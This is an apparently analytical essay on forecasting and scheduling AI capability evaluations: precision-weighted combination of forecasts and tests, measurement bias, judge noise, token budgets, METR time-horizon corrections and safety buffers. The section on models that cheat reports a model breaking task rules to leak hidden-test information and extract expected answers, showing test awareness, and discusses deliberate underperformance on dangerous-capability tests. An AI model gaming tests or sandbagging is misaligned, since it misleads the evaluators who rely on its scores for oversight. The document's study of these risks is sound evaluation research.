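A developer that has forecast a model's score and also tested the model can combine the two results into one estimate. The standard rule weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the forecast is F, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation s_f. The test has n independent questions, the result on a single question has standard deviation s_m, and the average score is T. The precision of the forecast is then 1/s_f² and that of the test is n/s_m², which gives:

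estimate = (F/s_f² + nT/s_m²) / (1/s_f² + n/s_m²)

variance of the estimate = 1 / (1/s_f² + n/s_m²)

Each question adds 1/s_m² to the total precision and the forecast adds 1/s_f², so the forecast adds as much precision as s_m²/s_f² questions. Halving the forecast error quadruples that number.

### How many questions a forecast replaces

If a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, each result is either 0 or 100 points and s_m is 50 points. Without a forecast, reaching a standard error of 2 points takes (50/2)² = 625 questions. For released models, the forecasts of van Adrichem and colleagues had a median error of 21 points with an ordinary scaling law and 4.3 points with hints. In a normal distribution, the median absolute error is about 0.67 standard deviations, so these medians correspond to standard deviations of about 31 and 6.4 points.

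| Forecast | Standard deviation | Worth in questions | Questions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 625 |
| Ordinary scaling law | 31 | 3 | 622 |
| Hinted scaling law | 6.4 | 62 | 563 |
| Hypothetical excellent forecast | 2 | 625 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured savings. A forecast has to be about as precise as the test before it can replace the test. The share of questions saved is the square of the ratio of the target standard error to s_f, so even the hinted forecast saves only a tenth of this test's questions. If the developer could accept a standard error of 5 points, the test would take 100 questions without a forecast, and the same forecast would replace 62 of them. How much precision is worth paying for depends mostly on how close the model is to a capability threshold.

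The table probably makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because extreme misses are more common in real forecasts than in a normal distribution. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 31 points, a miss of at least 88 points would occur about once in 200 forecasts. The ordinary law missed by that much on one Qwen2.5 model, and van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison had only 19 cases.

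Extreme misses also make it risky to apply the rule mechanically. Suppose the hinted forecast is 50%, and a test of 62 questions gives 80%. The forecast and the test are about equally precise, so the combined estimate is their average, 65%, with a standard error of 4.5 points. But if both error estimates were right, a gap of 30 points would occur in about one case in a thousand. More likely, either the forecast or the test is badly wrong, and the developer should find out which before averaging them.

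Some evaluation methods already use versions of this rule. In Cordero Encinar and colleagues' method, the estimate depends less on earlier models' results and more on the new model's own answers as the test goes on. Once the model has answered every question, no uncertainty about its benchmark score remains. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) starts from public results on other benchmarks. For a model with S successes and F failures, it uses a success rate of (S + ½)/(S + F + 1), so a model that fails all 20 attempts gets 2.4% instead of zero. It weights every benchmark equally, so one with hundreds of published results doesn't dominate the starting estimate.

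### Counting independent questions

The rule uses the number of independent questions, which is easy to overcount. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each, and the model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 questions, the standard error is actually 0.9 points. If the evaluator wants to estimate the model's score on new questions of the same kind, it is 4.1 points, because the sample contains only 100 questions.

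*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from repeated coding tests that the usual confidence interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

The miscount also gives the forecast too little weight. In this example, a forecast with a standard deviation of 6.4 points should get 29% of the weight in an estimate for new questions. An evaluator who wrongly counts 1,000 independent answers would give it 6%.

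### How test noise gets into the forecast

Forecasters fit their curves to test results, so noise in those results becomes forecast error, and extrapolation makes it larger. Suppose a developer tests two small models, the second trained with ten times the compute of the first, and draws a straight line through their scores y₁ and y₂. The forecast for the next tenfold step is 2y₂ − y₁. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the forecast's standard deviation is √(4 × 9 + 9) ≈ 6.7 points, even if the true trend is exactly linear.

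To bring that down to 2 points, the developer would have to ask each small model 3,125 questions, assuming scores near 50%. That is 6,250 questions in total to replace a test of 625. This can still make sense if the small models are much cheaper to run or the results already exist.

Heineman and colleagues measured how noise relates to forecast error on 30 benchmarks. They predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, from those of much smaller models. To measure noise, they calculated how much the score varied between the large model's last 30 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Noisier benchmarks had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65.

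Part of this correlation may arise because they divided both the noise and the forecast error by the model's score, so benchmarks with very low scores tend to have high values of both. But two of their experiments suggest that reducing noise improves forecasts. Averaging the last few checkpoints of each small model lowered the forecast error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. Replacing accuracy with bits per byte, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, lowered the error on 73% of them.

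Switching to bits per byte cut the relative error on GSM8K from 39% to 6%, but raised it on SQuAD, a reading test, from 8% to 28%. A developer that forecasts bits per byte also has to convert the result into a score.

Adding questions does not always reduce this kind of noise. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of the subjects in MMLU separated models better relative to the noise than the whole benchmark did. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

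Noise in the final test can also make a forecast look worse than it is. Suppose the gaps between forecasts and test results have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and the tests have an independent standard error of 4 points. The forecasts' own errors then have a standard deviation of only √(6.4² − 4²) = 5 points, which makes each forecast as informative as a test of 100 questions instead of about 60. Heineman and colleagues similarly suggest that noise in the large model's score limits how small the forecast error can be. A single forecast can beat that limit only by luck.

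### Why bias causes false confidence

Suppose that every test gives scores 3 points too low on average, perhaps because the evaluators use a poor prompt. The table shows how this affects tests of different lengths, assuming a true score near 50%. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, √(standard error² + 3²).

| Questions | Reported standard error | Typical error | Share of 95% intervals containing the true score |
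|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 91% |
| 625 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 68% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | almost none |

The larger tests give slightly better estimates but much less reliable intervals. With 10,000 questions, the evaluator reports a very small margin of error, and the estimate is nearly always off by more than that margin.

A forecast fitted to equally biased tests inherits the bias. In the two-model example, scores that are both 3 points too low produce a forecast that is 2 × (−3) − (−3) = −3 points off. The forecast and the new test then have these errors:

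forecast = true score + shared bias + forecast noise

test = true score + shared bias + test noise

Any bias that the forecast and the measurement share cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other to see whether they agree. Close agreement therefore shows that the noise is small, but the shared bias could be any size.

Suppose the forecast and the test both have random errors of 2 points and the same bias of 3 points. A developer who combines them as if they were independent will report a standard error of 1.4 points. Adding the forecast narrows the interval but leaves the bias at 3 points, so only 44% of the developer's 95% intervals will contain the true score, compared with 68% for the test alone.

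If the developer can estimate the likely size of the shared bias, s_b, a better formula is:

variance = s_b² + 1 / (1/s_f² + n/s_m²)

Here s_f covers only the errors that the forecast does not share with the test. With s_b at 3 points, the standard error in this example becomes 3.3 points. Adding questions cannot bring it below 3 points, which is the standard error that 278 unbiased questions would give.

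A forecast from a different source of evidence can reduce error that extra test questions can't. Suppose the test is so long that its only remaining error is a bias of about 3 points, and an unbiased forecast has independent errors of 6.4 points. Combining the two lowers the error slightly, to 2.7 points.

Shared errors matter less when the developer only wants to compare two models, because they largely cancel in the comparison. Wang gives the example of a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the evaluator treats its results and another model's as unrelated, the two scores must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each problem, reduces this to 2 to 4 points. A forecast of how much a new model will improve on the last one can therefore be more accurate than a forecast of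 its score. But the developer still needs to know the old model's true level to decide whether the new one has reached a threshold.

### Judges and prompts

Some error that looks like bias in one test would appear as noise if the evaluator repeated the test in a different way. For example, many evaluations use a second language model as a judge, and a strict judge marks down every answer. Adding more judges reduces this error, but adding more questions does not.

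In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate whether 141 answers were safe. Four chatbots gave the answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including differences that appeared only on particular answers or with particular prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating. In this study and another on political attitudes, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

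The true standard errors were therefore 2.1 to 3.3 times the reported ones, so the tests carried only about a tenth to a quarter of the information they appeared to. The combination rule should give a forecast correspondingly more weight against such a test, unless the forecaster fitted the forecast to ratings from the same judge.

Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every rating eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. He recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variation comes from before paying for a large test.

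The share of variance from each source differs between benchmarks. On MMLU, where software checks answers against a key, about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions, and average accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A pilot can also be small. The method of Tironi and colleagues estimated the spread of MMLU scores across prompts from 300 answers, with an average error of 3.7 points.

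### Computing budgets that are too small

Evaluators also underestimate models when they stop them too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software summarised earlier work when the conversation grew too long. On five benchmarks, six models gained this much on average over the usual budgets:

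| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain on the top two benchmarks varied widely between models. The other two benchmarks were cybersecurity tests. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, which is 20 times the token limit AISI used to estimate the cyber time horizon.

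How much of this gain counts as real capability is debatable. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit on most benchmarks if any of its submissions was correct. In half the attempts, they also told it whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Guessing until told that an answer is right does not show the same knowledge as answering correctly once. But an attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked, so the more generous score may be more realistic for cybersecurity.

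A constant bias from small budgets would shift the forecast and the test result by the same amount. A bias that grows with each model generation would also flatten the trend. Suppose four generations of models have true scores of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and a fixed budget lowers them by 2, 5, 8 and 11 points. The measured scores are then 38%, 45%, 52% and 59%. A forecaster who extends the trend in the first three will predict 59% for the fourth, matching the test. The forecast will seem perfect, although the model's true score is 11 points higher.

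McFadyen and colleagues found some evidence that the bias grows. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. But newer models also needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. Where newer models improve mainly in efficiency, a fixed budget could hold back the older models more and make the trend look too steep.

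They recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing generations over the same range. That is expensive, since the new limit for Humanity's Last Exam is 78 times the usual one. A developer could save money by testing a random sample of the questions at the higher limit and using the average gain to correct the score on the full set. It would have to repeat this for each new model, because the gain measured on one model may not apply to the next.

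### METR's correction to its time horizons

Bias can also enter after the test, when evaluators turn the results into an estimate. METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the sigmoid, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explained in March 2026 that its software had unintentionally penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

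The same post shows that fitting a curve can have a strange effect: better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours but occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR replaced all its results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so predicted success dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

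Errors in the human completion times cause another bias. METR measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. About 80% of its estimates are probably within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

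These errors affect a forecast of when a model will reach some level less than their size suggests. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress, and a 30% reduction is about nine weeks. But a new test with the same tasks and software would share these errors, so it could not reveal them.

### Models that cheat or recognise a test

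A much larger uncertainty arose when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often broke the rules of the tasks. In one case it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

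| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress at the doubling times METR published in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success can make the estimate too high, and leaving it out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

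METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead mostly on the long-term trend, in effect a forecast, along with other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones in software and research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The combination rule roughly supports this choice. If the trend forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, it should get about 86% of the weight when combined with the middle estimate, whose interval spans almost ten doublings (a standard deviation of about 2.5). With the interval for the lowest estimate, the forecast would get only 37%. But that interval is narrow because it is calculated by counting every cheating attempt as a failure, which leaves out the largest source of error, the doubt about whether they should all count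 as failures.

A forecast that relies on the trend would be as reassuring for a model far ahead of the trend as for an ordinary one. OpenAI's other scores provide some protection because they come from different tests. But they are less independent than they could be, since OpenAI supplied them and the model may have cheated on those tests too.

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol did this, and the cheating METR found would tend to raise scores. But METR worries that future models may seem better behaved only because they have learned to evade detection.

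Deliberate underperformance would be an especially bad form of bias, because it could be large and could affect only the tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model able to score 60% deliberately scores 30%, a longer test will only estimate the 30% more precisely. An independent forecast could help expose this. If earlier models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks got about 60% on the dangerous-capability test, a result of 30% would be a reason to investigate the new model, and averaging the forecast and the result would hide the discrepancy. This check works only if the earlier models did their best on both kinds of test and the new model did its best on the ordinary benchmarks.

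## How long can a developer wait between evaluations?

A developer that relies on a trend forecast instead of a new test is assuming that no model will cross a capability threshold before the next test. How long the developer can reasonably wait depends on how far models are from the threshold, how fast they are improving, and how large the errors in both estimates are likely to be.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 5 hours and the developer's threshold is 40 hours. The gap G is then 3 doublings. If capability grows by g doublings a year, the gap that remains after T years is G − gT. METR published a doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023. At that rate, g is 2.79 and the gap closes in 392 days.

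The developer doesn't know G or g exactly, so it has to stop waiting earlier. Let s_0 be the standard deviation of the error in the present gap, and s_g that of the error in the growth rate. After T years, the error in the rate has grown to s_g × T doublings. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the longest wait is the T that solves

G − gT = z·√(s_0² + s_g²T²)

Here z sets the accepted risk of crossing the threshold, and is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. The left side is the gap the developer expects to have left, and the right side is the largest error it wants to cover. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose smaller solution is the answer:

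(g² − z²s_g²)T² − 2gGT + (G² − z²s_0²) = 0

### Noise and wrong growth rates

METR's published intervals suggest plausible values for the errors. Its range for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to an s_0 of about 0.5 doublings, and its range for the doubling time since 2023 to an s_g of about 0.3 doublings a year. The second range assumes steady growth, so a cautious developer might double it to 0.6. The longest waits at a 5% risk are then:

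| Assumptions | Longest wait in days |
|---|---|
| No error at all | 392 |
| s_0 = 0.5, s_g = 0.6 | 253 |
| s_g halved to 0.3 | 274 |
| s_0 halved to 0.25 | 280 |
| Both halved | 315 |
| s_0 = 0.5, s_g = 0.6, but a doubling time of 88.6 days | 181 |

Halving the error in the growth rate lets the developer wait three weeks longer, and halving the error in the present gap adds almost four weeks. The second gain is slightly larger because the wait is short. Over 253 days, the error in the growth rate adds up to only 0.42 doublings, less than the 0.5 doublings of error in the present gap.

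The last row uses METR's estimate for models since 2024. Switching to it shortens the wait by 72 days, more than the 62 days gained by halving both errors.

The consequences are worse if the developer doesn't notice that the rate is wrong. Suppose it expects a doubling every 130.8 days and waits 253 days, while the real doubling time is 88.6 days. The best model will have advanced by 2.86 doublings, leaving a gap of 0.14 doublings to the threshold. Even counting only the error in the starting point, there is about a 39% chance that the model has crossed it. More precise data about the old trend would make the developer less safe in this case. If the data halved both errors, the developer would wait 315 days, and by then the model would have advanced by 3.56 doublings and almost certainly crossed the threshold.

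With an s_g of 0.6, growth as fast as METR's estimate since 2024 has only about a 1% chance. That seems too low, since the UK's AISI revised its cyber doubling time by a larger factor within three months. A developer could instead give each rate its own probability. With a 20% chance of the faster rate, an 80% chance of the slower one, and an s_g of 0.3 around each, the longest wait is about 228 days, more than six weeks shorter than the 274 days for the slower rate alone.

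The next test and the response to it also have to fit within these waits. According to METR, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because runs fail and people have to check the results for cheating. If the test takes two weeks and new safeguards take another eight, a developer with a limit of 253 days has to start testing by day 183, unless it is willing to stop using the model while it prepares the safeguards.

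### How large should the safety buffer be?

A developer can also fix the time between tests and use the formula to find the safety buffer, the distance below the threshold at which it has to respond:

buffer = gT + z·√(s_0² + s_g²T²)

With the values from the example, this gives:

| Time between tests | Expected progress in doublings | Buffer in doublings | Response level for a 40-hour threshold |
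|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.23 | 1.06 | 19 hours |
| Three months | 0.70 | 1.56 | 14 hours |
| Six months | 1.40 | 2.35 | 7.8 hours |
| One year | 2.79 | 4.08 | 2.4 hours |

A developer that tests once a year would have to respond at 2.4 hours, a level that the 5-hour model has already passed. Testing more often allows a smaller buffer, but even a developer that tests constantly needs at least 0.82 doublings to cover the error in each measurement, unless it uses a more precise test.

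Under the formula, the longest wait shrinks as models approach the threshold, so a fixed schedule becomes unsafe. It is 357 days when the gap is 4 doublings, 143 days at 2 doublings, and 23 days at 1. METR's evaluation alone can take two weeks, so a developer that close to the threshold would have to test almost continuously or put the safeguards in place without waiting for another result.

If progress speeds up, the developer can test more often or respond at a lower capability level. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows both if the rate of progress makes its buffer inadequate. But the developer has to notice the change in time, which is hard with few tests.

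### Calendar time or effective compute?

Developers can set the interval between evaluations in months or in effective compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes both as current practices.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs counts as 2 × 10²⁵. The policy called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer. That left a factor of 1.5 to cover the training that continued during the test and any errors. Its successor, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on risk reports.

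A developer that sets its testing intervals by effective compute will test more often when it scales up faster and less often when it slows down. Suppose a company usually increases its effective compute fourfold each year, then buys enough processors for a 64-fold increase in a single run. An annual test might examine only the finished model, whereas a rule based on fourfold steps would require tests at 4, 16 and 64 times the old level. The first two, which would take place during training, might underestimate the model's capabilities, as Anthropic acknowledged, because the model would not yet have been fully fine-tuned.

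*The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies where to place checks in a long chain of reasoning or production steps, so that a bad outcome can be traced to the step that caused it. Evenly spaced checks are best if every step loses the same amount of information, but checks should be closer together where steps lose more. By analogy, a developer should space its tests by expected progress rather than by months, because progress can vary from month to month.

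But effective compute leaves out improvements made after training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. Its effective compute had not changed, so a rule based on compute alone would not have required another test. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required a test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. A developer that uses both limits should test when it reaches either one.

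Many companies instead assess a model when they release it, which can be too late for dangers that arise while the company uses the model internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for risks from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### Each evaluation also improves the next forecast

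A developer that skips a test loses a data point as well as a safety check. Suppose capability grows steadily, and each test measures it with an independent error of 0.5 doublings. When the developer fits a straight line to the results, the standard error of the growth rate is

0.5 / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

where t is the date of each test in years and t̄ is the average date. Over two years, three yearly tests give an error of 0.35 doublings a year, and nine quarterly tests give 0.26.

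If the gap is 3 doublings and s_0 is 0.5, six extra tests let the developer wait only six days longer. They reduce the growth-rate error from 0.35 to 0.26, which extends the wait from 271 days to 277. The length of the record matters more than the number of tests, since quarterly tests over four years would reduce the error to 0.10. But a longer record includes older models, whose growth rate may no longer apply.

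The calculation also shows why it is dangerous to assume steady growth when choosing a schedule. The middle of the three yearly tests adds nothing to the estimate of a constant rate, because it falls on the average date of the tests. A developer sure of steady growth could skip it, but then could not tell whether progress had been slow in the first year and fast in the second.

Frequent tests are more valuable when the rate of progress changes. Suppose the gap to the threshold is 3 doublings, and the doubling time falls from 130.8 to 88.6 days just after a test. A developer that tests quarterly responds when the gap falls below 1.56 doublings. The gap is 1.97 doublings after three months and 0.94 after six, so the developer responds before the threshold is reached unless an error in the six-month test hides the danger. The chance of such an error is 11%, compared with the 39% risk for the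 developer that waits 253 days.

The developer that tests quarterly might not know that progress had sped up, because after six months the model is only about 0.7 doublings ahead of the old forecast, not much more than the error of a single test. The tests protect the developer mostly by remeasuring the remaining gap, which works whatever caused the change.

Later tests can also be cheaper than the first. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a series of tests in which earlier results still hold for stronger AI systems, so only tasks between the old and new capability levels provide new information.

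But evaluators have to measure the same thing each time for the results to show a trend. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches. A second regular reviewer, who joined in May, gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did for the same batches. The raw scores therefore showed almost no trend, although the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations once adjusted for reviewer strictness. This adjustment was possible only because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. Capability evaluators who change their tasks or their AI judge need a similar overlap, such as a few models tested with both the old and new versions.

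### Choosing an interval by cost

Factories have long faced the problem of how often to inspect a process that can go wrong unnoticed. Zhang and Esposito apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They assume that an agent's reliability drifts at random, so that the variance of the operator's estimate grows by q each week after a test. If a test costs c and each unit of variance costs the operator κ dollars a week, testing every h weeks has an average weekly cost of roughly

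c/h + κqh/2

The first term falls as tests become rarer, and the second rises because the operator acts on older information. The cheapest interval is h = √(2c/(κq)). If a test costs $3,000 and κq is $60, meaning that the weekly loss grows by $60 for every week since the last test, the best interval is 10 weeks. The operator then spends $300 a week on testing and loses an average of $300 a week to outdated information. If q were four times as large, the best interval would be 5 weeks.

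Zhang and Esposito estimated how soon an evaluation goes out of date, because they did not know the firm's costs and so could not calculate the best interval between evaluations. If the firm changed nothing and stopped testing, it would take about five weeks for its uncertainty to grow as large as the effect of its largest software update. Given the 95% interval for the drift rate, this could take from 1 to 21 weeks.

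Even the five weeks may be misleading, because the agent's score changed mostly in a few steps. One came in late May, when the firm recorded no update to the agent. When the researchers accounted for that step and the known updates separately, the estimated drift between the remaining tests fell to zero. A formula for gradual drift is a poor guide to how long a result will last if the next change is sudden.

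The best interval also depends on what the operator can do about a bad result. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) calculates when an insurer should renew a contract for AI that reads mammograms. For screening, it is best to renew after 25.4 months if the model's performance declines slowly and after 11.5 months if it declines fast. For diagnosis with a slow decline, the best interval is 32 months, or 46.5 months if the operator can adjust the model's decision threshold during the contract.

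These methods minimise average cost, which works less well for dangerous capabilities than for a product whose faults the operator can repair. The cost formula assumes that capability is as likely to fall as to rise, but the best models keep improving. It also treats a small excess over the expected level as a small loss, even though that excess may be enough to cross a threshold.

Some systems lengthen the interval after good results. *Cadence* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a coding agent after a set number of steps. If the agent needs only light guidance, the monitor adds a fixed number of steps to the interval, up to a maximum. If the agent is misbehaving seriously, the monitor returns to the shortest interval. This saves effort when past behaviour predicts future behaviour well. It could be the wrong approach for a capability threshold, because a steadily improving model would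 be judged safe at every test until it neared the threshold, and by then the developer would be testing least often.

### Acting on the upper bound of a forecast

A developer can make it a rule to respond as soon as its forecast's upper bound reaches the capability threshold. The forecast has to be for the date by which the developer could respond to the next test, because a bound for today's model doesn't account for progress during the wait.

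The interval formula is one version of this rule. With z at 1.645, the real capability should exceed the bound 5% of the time. The upper end of an ordinary 95% interval (z = 1.96) is stricter, because the real capability should exceed it only 2.5% of the time. Using it would shorten the 253-day wait to 231 days.

METR used an upper bound of this kind in November 2025 to judge whether OpenAI might develop a dangerous model within the next six months. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR drew repeated random samples from its test data and calculated a present horizon and a growth rate from each. It then extended each trend forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before release. The upper bound for each future date was the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

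METR projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about five times the present one. It thought that most similar methods would give less than 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose either of the two dangers it was considering: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that obtains and defends the resources to run independently of people. This conclusion held only if the trend did not break, and METR had been making such projections for just eight months.

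The later data don't allow a fair check of that bound, which covered only OpenAI's models. METR's tracker has no time horizon for GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI released in April 2026. The 16-hour warning that METR added along with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May suggests that Anthropic's model had passed 13 hours 25 minutes. That wouldn't disprove a bound on OpenAI's models, but a bound for one developer may be a poor guide to its rivals' models.

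The rule requires a developer with a poor forecast to act earlier. This rewards better forecasting, but it also rewards developers for underestimating their errors. In the example, a developer that reports an s_g of 0.3 instead of 0.6 can wait three weeks longer, whether or not its forecast has improved.

A regulator could compare a developer's past bounds with later results, but it would need a long record. If bounds that should fail 5% of the time actually fail 15% of the time, there is still an 18% chance that at most one of 20 independent forecasts will fail. At one forecast per quarter, 20 results would take five years.

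The risk a developer accepts also adds up across capabilities. If it tracks ten independent capabilities and waits until each has a 5% risk of crossing its threshold, the chance of at least one crossing is about 40%. To keep the total at 5%, it could accept only about 0.5% for each.

Barnett and Thiergart raise the more basic objection that a test can show only the minimum a model can do. Evaluators cannot reliably tell whether they have found its best performance, as the results for GPT-4 Turbo show. An upper bound on future test scores is therefore not an upper bound on capability. Forecasters can add an allowance for better elicitation. If better tools might add one doubling, the developer should treat a gap of three doublings as a gap of two, which cuts the wait from 253 days to 143. The allowance is hard to estimate because future gains from elicitation may exceed past ones.

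### Do warning signs come first?

A safety buffer works only if developers can measure something that changes before a model becomes dangerous. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argue that dangerous capabilities can be broken down into weaker "precursory capabilities" that evaluators can detect long before a model reaches a red line. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes standard measures of these precursory capabilities and adopts Pistillo and Stix's definition of them as "but for" skills, without which a model could not take a certain action.

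If a dangerous action requires a particular skill, a model that lacks the skill can't yet carry out the action, so a cheap test for the skill could be very informative about the current model. But the developer can't use the result to decide how long to wait before the next evaluation, because models may not acquire the skill long before they can carry out the action. Suppose a cyberattack requires planning, programming and avoiding detection, and models can already plan and program. The first model that learns to avoid detection will be able to carry out the attack immediately, so a test for that skill gives no advance warning.

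In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart also question whether evaluators can know that a skill is necessary, since a model might find another way to cause the same harm. Their companion paper adds that a model might lack a skill when tested but pick it up later from information in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails tests of several component skills could therefore be closer to being dangerous than its results suggest.

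Testing more often can help if a warning sign appears only shortly before the danger. But if the same improvement in training produces both at once, developers can't get advance warning, however often they test.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition suggest what a short warning might look like. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version scored 80%. If training compute grew in proportion to size, a developer testing after every fourfold increase in compute would have tested one version in between, with about 52 billion parameters. The developer could have anticipated the jump if it had treated the 8% score as a warning rather than a failure.

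Developers could examine many harmless pairs of skills like this, recording which skill appeared first and how much progress separated the two. The smallest gaps would matter most for safety. If one pair in twenty were separated by less than a doubling, a developer that allowed a 5% risk could not rely on a warning sign to appear more than a doubling ahead. But harmless skills may be a poor guide to dangerous ones, and *Declare and Justify* warns that there may be few generations of models left to build a track record.

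The harm from a missed warning depends on the type of risk. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, the developer can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it, as long as nobody steals it first. If the worry is that the model will act against its developer, Barnett and Thiergart point out that the harm could begin during training or internal use, before the final test.

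## How should a limited testing budget be spent?

A developer that has decided when to test still has to choose which tests to pay for. Tests reveal little when they are so easy that the model passes them all or so hard that it fails them all. The more accurately the developer can forecast the next model's capability level, the better it can divide its money between easy and hard tests.

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han turn this choice into a calculation. They measure danger on a single scale, y, and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how good the tests around level y are at revealing that a model has reached it. Tests above the model's true level, y_t, always fail. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test reveals, so it can be too low but never too high.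 The chance that it is no higher than some level ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ up to y_t

The estimate stays that low only if every test between ŷ and the true level misses, and multiplying the chances of each miss gives the exponential. The chance that every test covering one full level misses is 14% (e^−2) if r is 2 throughout, and 61% (e^−0.5) if r is 0.5.

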